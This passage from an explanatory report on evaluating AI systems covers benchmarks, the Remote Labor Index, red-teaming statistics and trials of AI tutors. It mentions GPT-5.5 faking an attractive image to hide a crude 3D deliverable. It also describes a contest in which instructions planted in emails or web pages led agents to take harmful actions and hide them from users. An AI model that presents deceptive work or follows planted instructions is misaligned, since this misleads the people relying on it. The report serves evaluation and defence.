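AITE is still very small. Participation is voluntary, and NIST will accept only a few more tests and models in the current phase, although it hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. NIST warns on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, or treat a result as an endorsement. Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot check them for faulty answer keys like those the Princeton researchers found in τ-bench. The most useful feature for a public agency may be the chance to submit its own data. A benefits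 office, for example, could learn more from a hidden test based on its case files than from any public leaderboard.

### Saturated tests

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If two models score 97% and 98% on a benchmark of 198 questions, their results differ by two questions, and a couple of mistakes in the answer key could reverse their order.

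Hong and colleagues, of Epoch AI, observe that models reach near-perfect scores on new benchmarks year after year, while AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They suggest that designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. A near-perfect score may therefore show only that the test is too easy for current models.

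Epoch has since turned its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, into tests with rubrics. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small organisation judging models by its own standards, but other employers could copy its approach.

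### Does the test measure the right thing?

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are secret and models score well below the maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 questions. A reader who concludes that the model has strong reasoning ability must assume that the result would hold for differently worded questions, other formats and real use. Adding more questions of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but does not justify that assumption.

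Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will handle large numbers, which is difficult for language models. A SNAP benchmark in which every applicant earns exactly $1,500 a month would have the same weakness, because real applicants' wages are irregular and include odd cents.

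One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two long-standing criteria from psychology. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (*convergent validity*). The scores should also correlate less strongly with tests of something else (*discriminant validity*). A mathematics benchmark that correlates as strongly with reading tests as with other mathematics benchmarks may be measuring general ability, or simply how well models follow instructions.

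In Bean and colleagues' review of benchmark papers, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with people.

These figures come from 29 experts who read papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, so they omit many tests by AI companies and almost all recent agent benchmarks. When second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are too large for that uncertainty to explain. A buyer should not assume that a published benchmark measures what its title suggests.

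### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) addresses construct validity by using work that clients have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected past projects from freelancers, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and product designs. They kept 240, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. They keep 230 of the projects private to limit contamination.

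Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of accepted projects is the *automation rate*. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The test was too hard to separate it from several rivals, which were only one or two projects behind. Judges therefore also chose which of two AI deliverables came closer to meeting the brief, which gave a usable ranking even when both had failed.

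By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% that November. Better tools and bigger budgets account for part of the increase, but anyone quoting the original figure after 13 months would still have understated the latest score by a factor of sixteen. Chance can't explain a change of this size. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but the usual formulas suggest roughly 1 to 5% for the first result and 35 to 47% for the latest. Policy papers and tenders that quote a benchmark score should therefore give its date.

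Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then greatly overrated newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It must have passed at least about one in eight of GPT-5.5's failures. In one of them, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress.

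Mazeika and colleagues report that the human judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but judges can agree this often by chance when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex. Acceptance rates are now around 40%, so a new agreement figure would be far more informative than the original.

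The index also excludes any project that involves talking to the client. A benefits chatbot does little besides talk to residents, so even a score of 100% would give the county very little evidence of how well it would serve them.

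## Red-teaming and attack success rates

Benchmarks of ordinary SNAP questions also don't test how the chatbot responds to a resident or fraudster who wants it to misbehave. Red-teaming tests this by deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. The testers can be staff, hired specialists, members of the public competing for prizes, or other AI models. At the benefits office, they might try to obtain residents' case files or get the chatbot to coach an applicant in hiding income. Much red-teaming tries to get past a model's refusals, and testers call an input that succeeds a *jailbreak*.

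### From finding flaws to counting them

A tester who gets one case file out of the chatbot has proved that it can leak files, and the vendor can start work on the fault without knowing how many attempts it took. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of result an existence proof and does not object to it. The paper points out that red-teaming has traditionally supplied this sort of qualitative information, and that Anthropic described red-teaming in 2024 as a possible first step towards quantitative tests.

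Automation has made successful attacks easy to count, because programs can now generate thousands of attacks and AI judges can mark the replies. The *attack success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Developers and researchers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, that a fix has worked, or that a new attack method works better than an old one.

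Red-teaming is useful for finding flaws but poor for measuring how common they are. Red-teamers follow hunches, drop approaches that aren't working and repeat those that are, so their success rate depends heavily on how they chose to search. To estimate how common a flaw is, evaluators have to decide beforehand what they will try and how often.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparisons of attack success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Suppose, in their example, that a medical trial finds that 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three years in the other, no one would accept that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part. In their view, red-teaming studies regularly make this kind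 of mistake.

An attack success rate is an estimate of a probability, and that probability depends on a *threat model*, a description of the attack that the evaluators have in mind. It has three parts:

- success criteria, which define the replies that count as undesirable (must the chatbot reveal a resident's income, or is it enough to confirm that the resident has a case?)
- a distribution of harmful goals, meaning what attackers want and how often they want it
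- the attacker's conditions, such as what they know about the system, which tools they have and how many tries they get

Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. *Measurement validity* means that each rate is a sound estimate of its quantity. Confidence intervals can't establish either, because they account only for chance variation. A precise definition isn't enough either. Evaluators could define an unsafe reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such replies perfectly, but they would learn nothing about safety.

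### One try or 392

The main example in the paper comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 compared their own jailbreaking method with a well-known rival on Meta's Llama 2. They reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival. They generated one reply to each harmful request with the rival method, but 392 with their own (eight under each of 49 settings). A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392, and a separate judge decided whether it counted as a success.

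If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, a 39% chance in 50 and a 98% chance in 392. Because the number of tries changes the result so much, one-try and many-try rates should not be compared directly. Either could be the right choice for the benefits office. The one-try rate fits the risk from a resident who asks an improper question once, while the many-try rate fits the risk from a determined fraudster, provided that nothing locks the fraudster out after the first twenty failures.

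Huang and colleagues had claimed that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the replies more varied.

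Two models with the same one-try attack success rate can offer very different protection against an attacker who keeps trying. In a hypothetical case, one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another has a one-in-five chance of complying with any of them on each try. Both have a one-try rate of 20%. After 49 tries at each request, the first model's rate is still 20%, but the second's is almost 100%.

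Repetition may also explain much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaking methods about 50 tries, but gave the plain requests they compared them with only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, 83% succeeded against one of the Llama 2 models. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so this doesn't prove that the elaborate methods are worthless, but anyone advertising a new one should first show that it works better than repeating a plain request.

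Besides the number of tries, an attack's success rate can depend on whether it is made in a single message or spread over a conversation. Cisco (2026) found that the difference between the two rates ranged from −35 to +55 percentage points, depending on the model, so a ranking of models based on single-message attacks might not hold for conversations.

### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Two rates can estimate the same quantity and both be inaccurate, for example because the list of requests is flawed. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, they reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models despite the company's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy that was probably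 in force. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A high rate on such a list may show only that the models answered reasonable questions.

Comparing categories is also a problem because nobody has matched their requests for difficulty. A model may appear weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the test's designers wrote hate speech requests that were easier to refuse.

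The judge is another source of error. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of real successes caught) × *α* + (share of failed attacks wrongly flagged) × (1 − *α*)

In this invented example, an AI judge decides whether attacks on two vendors' chatbots, A and B, succeeded. It catches 90% of the successful attacks on each, but it often mistakes B's wordy refusals for compliance.

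| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 5% |
| Real successes caught | 90% | 90% |
| Failed attacks wrongly flagged | 2% | 10% |
| Reported rate | 0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8% | 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14.0% |

System B is twice as hard to break, but its reported attack success rate is higher. False alarms account for 9.5 of its 14 points. This error especially affects safe systems because nearly all attacks on them fail, and the judge may wrongly count any failed attack as a success.

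The office could correct the reported rates if it knew the judge's error rates for each system. Rearranging the formula gives *α* = (reported rate − false alarm rate)/(catch rate − false alarm rate), which for B is (14 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 5%. To find those error rates, people would have to mark a sample of each system's replies by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies rarely report judge accuracy separately for each model. A single accuracy figure can't replace the two error rates. In their example, a judge is right 80% of the time on two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

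Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful reply, which rarely happened with other models. Their results also changed with the judge. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT, which reversed the order. Judge errors can also change the ranking of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

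People who mark replies by hand still need a definition of a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated judges with human labels, which include a middle category for partial success. The paper counts partial successes as successes. This is defensible, but counting them as failures would give lower attack success rates for the same replies.

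### Do shared contests and fixed attack sets solve the problem?

An obvious answer to these problems is to test every system in the same way. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, presents the consortium's jailbreak benchmark as a standardised framework for doing this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) favours supplementing fixed tests with public contests, because real attackers keep adapting. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that contest results can help users judge the risks of different models.

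The contest that CAISI helped to analyse is a good test of the idea. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a document that an applicant uploads. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from its user.

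The design deals with several of the problems above. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced a similar number of people (130 to 160), and software checked in most scenarios whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Even so, the results yield several different "success rates" for the same model:

| What the evaluators counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
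|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt in the contest | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of a fixed set of successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |
| Share of 37 scenarios that someone broke at least once | 35% | 100% |

Claude has the lower rate on every row, which is fairly strong evidence that it was harder to break than Gemini under these conditions. But Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's on the first row and only three times on the last. Gemini also had the highest rate of any model in the contest, but on the fixed set Qwen3 VL had the highest, at 53%.

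The reason is that the organisers built the set from 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model, and most of these were taken from successful attacks on the weaker models. Only 44 were taken from successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and those worked in 44 to 81% of attempts against the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude. Including more of the attacks that had beaten Claude would have raised the attack success rate for every model, so the rates depend on which attacks were chosen, even though every model faced the same ones.

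The attack success rate also depends on the success criteria. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but about half of those failed the other criteria, mainly because its reply showed a sign that something had gone wrong, which left a success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to an office that mainly fears the action itself, such as an agent closing a resident's case. The contestants could also see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues consider this more generous to attackers than real conditions, and warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment.

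Rates from different contests are even harder to compare. Participants in the 13-model contest submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts at an earlier contest, or 3.4%, but gives an average success rate of 12.7%. That contest's organiser, the security company Gray Swan, divided successes by conversations and found no model above 6.5%, so the 12.7% must come from another way of counting or averaging.

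Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports attack success rates of 0.3 to 11.4% for 24 models in a November 2026 contest, where an attempt is a single user message. The prize incentives also changed. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe had $40,000 in prizes, while *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 for the new series. A fall from 0.5% for the best model in one contest to 0.3% in another is therefore not evidence that models have become safer.

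MLCommons' benchmark applies every tactic to every request, which avoids the uneven effort of a contest. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 models on 1,200 hazardous prompts, first unaltered and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The average share of acceptable replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a difference they call the *resilience gap*. Every model did worse under attack. But some tactics were much more effective than others, and the score weights them equally, so adding weak ones makes every model look more resilient. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on which tactics they include.

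Their judge is a bigger problem. On a test sample of rewritten prompts, it missed 17.1% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. At that rate it would flag 29.7% of a perfectly safe model's replies, yet it flagged only 20.1% of the replies to the unaltered prompts, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on those replies. Part of the resilience gap may therefore come from the judge raising more false alarms when a prompt contains an attack. If the sample's error rates hold for the attacked prompts, the formula above gives a true share of harmful replies of about 19%, not the 40% reported.

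Goel and colleagues say this accuracy would be unacceptable in a finished version of the benchmark. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which helps cancel the judge's errors, but only if the judge makes similar errors on both models. They also tested only open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) and withheld their names, so a buyer can't use the results to choose a product.

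Even a standardised test can mix different kinds of system in one table. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that includes an adversarial test. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those include, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is reasonable for assessing criminal misuse, since a criminal can download a model and run it without them, but it is the wrong threat model for a benefits office that would run an open-weight model behind its own filters.

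Shared tests remove some of the worst mismatches, such as comparing results from one attempt with results from 392, and large differences within one contest deserve attention. But the judge's accuracy may still vary between systems, and a buyer still has to ask whether the organisers' threat model resembles its own.

### When red-teamers find nothing

Suppose red-teamers make 300 independent attempts on the office's chatbot and all fail. By the same calculation used for flawless agent tasks, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same reasoning holds for any number of attempts, so a test in which every attack fails can't rule out success by an attacker who tries as many times.

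The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that future attackers will draw on the same attacks as the testers. In the contest reported in 2025, participants eventually broke every model on every type of misbehaviour, although most individual attempts failed. When the researchers turned successful attacks into a fixed set, a single query caused violations in 20 to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten queries raised this to nearly 100% for most models, so a tester who stopped after one query per scenario would have missed many of the flaws.

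*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports the cost of an attack instead of a success rate. It estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests is not counted. For Grok 4.5, $58 bought a jailbreak that was universal in every field tested. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would likely cost more than $14,000. The comparison is useful because all four models in the study faced the same toolkit under the same conditions. However, FAR.AI says the result does not certify the two stronger models as safe. The testers held some attacks back, and for some models a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many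 universal jailbreaks.

An attack success rate also counts an attack that extracts a rude joke the same as one that extracts a working method for stealing case files. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. For the benefits office, a vendor's report of three leaks, with their severity and the fixes, could be more useful than a report of none after two days of testing. If the vendor reports no leaks, the office should ask who ran the tests, for how long, with what access and on which version, and should have the tests repeated when the vendor changes the model.

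## Trials and field studies with people

Benchmarks and red-teaming test what a system does, but the benefits office also needs to know whether the system makes caseworkers better at their jobs.

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI system with people who do not, on the same task. In a field study, researchers follow people using a system in their ordinary work, often without a comparison group. Monitoring after release continues for as long as a system is in use, and relies on usage records, complaints and spot checks. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that Khan Academy found most students made little use of the tutor, and that it redesigned the site in 2026 so that Khanmigo starts automatically. Monitoring revealed the low use, but it couldn't show whether the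 students who did use the tutor learned more because of it.

Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for studies of how AI might help people do harm. OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions, so an "uplift" figure in a developer's report may not come from a study of people.

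### Random assignment and the comparison group

People who choose to use an AI tool often differ from people who don't. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona whose teachers could set them exercises on Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less, a difference that would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. But the pupils who used Goblins more may have been more motivated, and might have scored higher even without it.

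In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide who gets the AI. The group with the AI and the group without it then tend to have similar proportions of motivated and reluctant people, so a later difference between the groups comes from either the assignment or chance.

The comparison group might have no help, its usual tools or an internet search engine. The Frontier Model Forum defines controlled studies of AI in biology as those that compare AI with alternative resources. The choice matters because uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, so it depends on the comparison group as well as the model. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers with good suggestions scored 76%, 27 percentage points more than those without help. If the comparison group had been given a good manual and scored 70% (an invented figure), the uplift would have been only six points.

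Comparison groups that don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI features and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. Both tend to make the measured uplift smaller. The smaller figure may suit a buyer whose staff already have AI-assisted search and who wants to know what a new product would add, but it could mislead a regulator who wants to know the full effect of AI.

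### How many people a trial needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task without AI and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 10%. For two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

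Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The number needed falls quickly as the effect gets larger:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
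| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false alarms for new claims about AI's effects. This would raise the number of people needed in the third row to about 730 per group.

A small trial that finds no effect is poor evidence that an AI system makes no difference. With 50 people in each group, researchers would miss a real rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% about five times in six. *STREAM* asks developers to state what their uplift studies have enough statistical power to detect, which matters most when a developer cites a null result as a sign of safety.

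Some researchers think it is a mistake to pursue statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a practice run with volunteers, that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour, since regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such description is useful for understanding why a tool helps, but it can't establish whether a success rate has doubled, and some regulatory decisions depend on that.

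Large trials are expensive. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recently paid software developers $50 an hour. At that rate, fees alone for 860 people working two days each would come to almost $690,000.

Trials in schools often need even more people, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to have similar results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, but the researchers assigned pupils by whole classroom, and there were only 48 classrooms. The margin of error suggests the trial was only about as precise as one that assigned 300 pupils individually.

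Recruitment, teaching and analysis also take time, and developers release new models in the meantime. In fall 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a university study assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The model was more than two years old when they published their results in October 2026, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

### Three trials of AI tutors

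Three trials reported in 2026 gave very different results for tools that all go by the name of "AI tutor".

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Junior secondary pupils in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| What researchers assigned at random | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
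| AI tool | Gemini's Guided Learning, in teacher-led lessons | Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo | GPT-4o assistant on the course website |
| Comparison group | Standard lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use of the AI | 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours | The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
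| Outcome | Specially written maths test | District maths test | Final course grades |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini in half of their weekly maths lessons. They introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, then led a class discussion and summed up. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini, an important safeguard because Google was testing its own product. The estimated gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, but the 95% interval runs from almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations) to 0.49. Google and Fab AI say the teachers' work was as essential as the technology. Gemini also changed from version 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, so the result can't be attributed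 to either version alone.

The Tennessee trial didn't isolate the AI's effect either. Pupils in the assigned grades got both an AI tutor and new exercises matched to their test scores, and many pupils in the comparison grades had other practice software. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Pupils messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. When they did, they mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. The researchers conclude that the gains probably came from structured practice, though they can't rule out some contribution from the tutor.

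Another experiment in the same district comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils to practice software with or without AI support. They also varied whether pupils had to master a skill before moving on. Combining AI with the mastery requirement produced the most encouraging results on a later test, but these were only marginally significant.

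The university result is the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that too few students used the assistant for a large effect on average grades to be plausible. The estimated loss across all the courses was 0.29 standard deviations. If it came entirely from the 15% of students who used the assistant, they would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Most of these students used the assistant only a few times, and 40% had just one session.

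The loss must therefore have come largely from something else, if it was real. Instructors may have run their courses differently once they had the assistant, or chance may have put tougher graders in one group, which is quite possible with only 30 instructors. The estimate for all courses is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. In addition, the assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, though it does provide good evidence that students won't necessarily use an assistant when it is available.

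*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a larger trial, with 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and learning improved, in contrast to the single-university trial. The different results may be due to the design of the tools, but the trials also differed in their institutions and measures.

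Reporting every effect in standard deviations doesn't make the trials comparable, because the size of the unit depends on how widely scores vary in the reference group. Converting effects into months of schooling can make them even less comparable. Google and Fab AI equate the gain of 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, based on typical rates of progress in low- and middle-income countries. The organisation that commissioned the Goblins study equated 0.11 standard deviations with three months. At that rate, the Sierra Leone gain would equal only seven months.

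Readers also need to check whether an effect is an average for everyone offered the tool or an estimate for full participation. The Sierra Leone figure of 0.26 is an average for all pupils in the assigned classrooms, including those who missed sessions. The estimate for completing the full 12 hours is 0.38, and the corresponding figure for a full year of participation in Tennessee is 0.14. A vendor who compared the 0.38 with Tennessee's 0.06 would exaggerate the gap between the two programmes. A public body usually needs the average for everyone offered the tool, because buying access doesn't ensure that people use it.

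These trials can't show whether Gemini is a better tutor than Khanmigo, because the pupils, lessons, comparison groups and tests differed as well as the AI. They do suggest that how a school organises the use of a tool can matter a great deal. To compare the tools, researchers would have to assign them at random within one trial, or at least use the same tasks, outcome measures and kind of comparison group across trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of such trials, describes shared libraries of standard tasks as one emerging solution.

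### METR's trials with software developers

Repeating a trial can be difficult even for the same team. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that they would take 38 to 39% less time, according to the abstract quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the tools of that time.

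METR began a new trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five but makes no difference to the rest. Using AI throughout would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI doesn't help, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment can't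 correct this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before METR randomizes them.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led to more refusals. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while waiting, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the trial understated the effect.

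Each of METR's possible solutions has a drawback. Higher pay for short, intensive sessions might persuade more people to work without AI, but the sessions would be less like normal work. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones AI is best at, but the developers would no longer be working on their own projects. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would make recruitment harder and reduce statistical power.

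### How much weight policy should give to trials

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that benchmarks measure "first-order" effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, while many policy questions concern "second-order" effects, the longer-term results of people using AI. They call for more field testing to study these longer-term effects. The tutor trials support their argument, because testing Khanmigo's maths could not have shown how rarely pupils would ask it for help.

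Other kinds of evaluation also matter for policy, because a regulator may have to decide on a model within weeks of its release, long before a trial with people could finish. Trials also cover few uses. An office that runs five benefit programmes in three languages would need fifteen trials to test every combination. *Principles and Guidelines* advises treating any single trial as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

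Researchers can reduce the delay by running short trials and using current models, as Google and Fab AI did when they let teachers use whichever Gemini version was current. *StudentBench* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and adds new AI tutors as they appear instead of starting again. The fairest comparisons are between tutors available at the same time, because students who join later may differ from those who joined earlier.

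Trials can also help check faster tests. In a post on the lessons of a biology trial, METR (2026) published a proposal to run trials about every six months to validate benchmarks. If people's results in the trials tend to rise and fall with benchmark scores, regulators can put more trust in the benchmarks between trials. According to the post, a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operations, is a bigger obstacle than cost.

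Some findings also remain useful after the model in the trial has been replaced. The Los Angeles results, for example, show how caseworkers respond to suggestions of a given accuracy, so they can inform decisions about any later chatbot whose accuracy an office knows. The results may become outdated, though, if caseworkers come to trust chatbots more or less as they get used to them.

A public body about to roll out a tool across a service has the strongest reason to want a trial, but it may be too small to run a useful one. If the benefits office divided 60 caseworkers into two equal groups, the trial would have 80% power to detect only effects of about 0.72 standard deviations or larger, nearly three times the gain in Sierra Leone. The office would do better to run a joint trial with other counties, or to rely on a published trial in a similar office and monitor its own results closely.

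## When two runs of the same test can be compared

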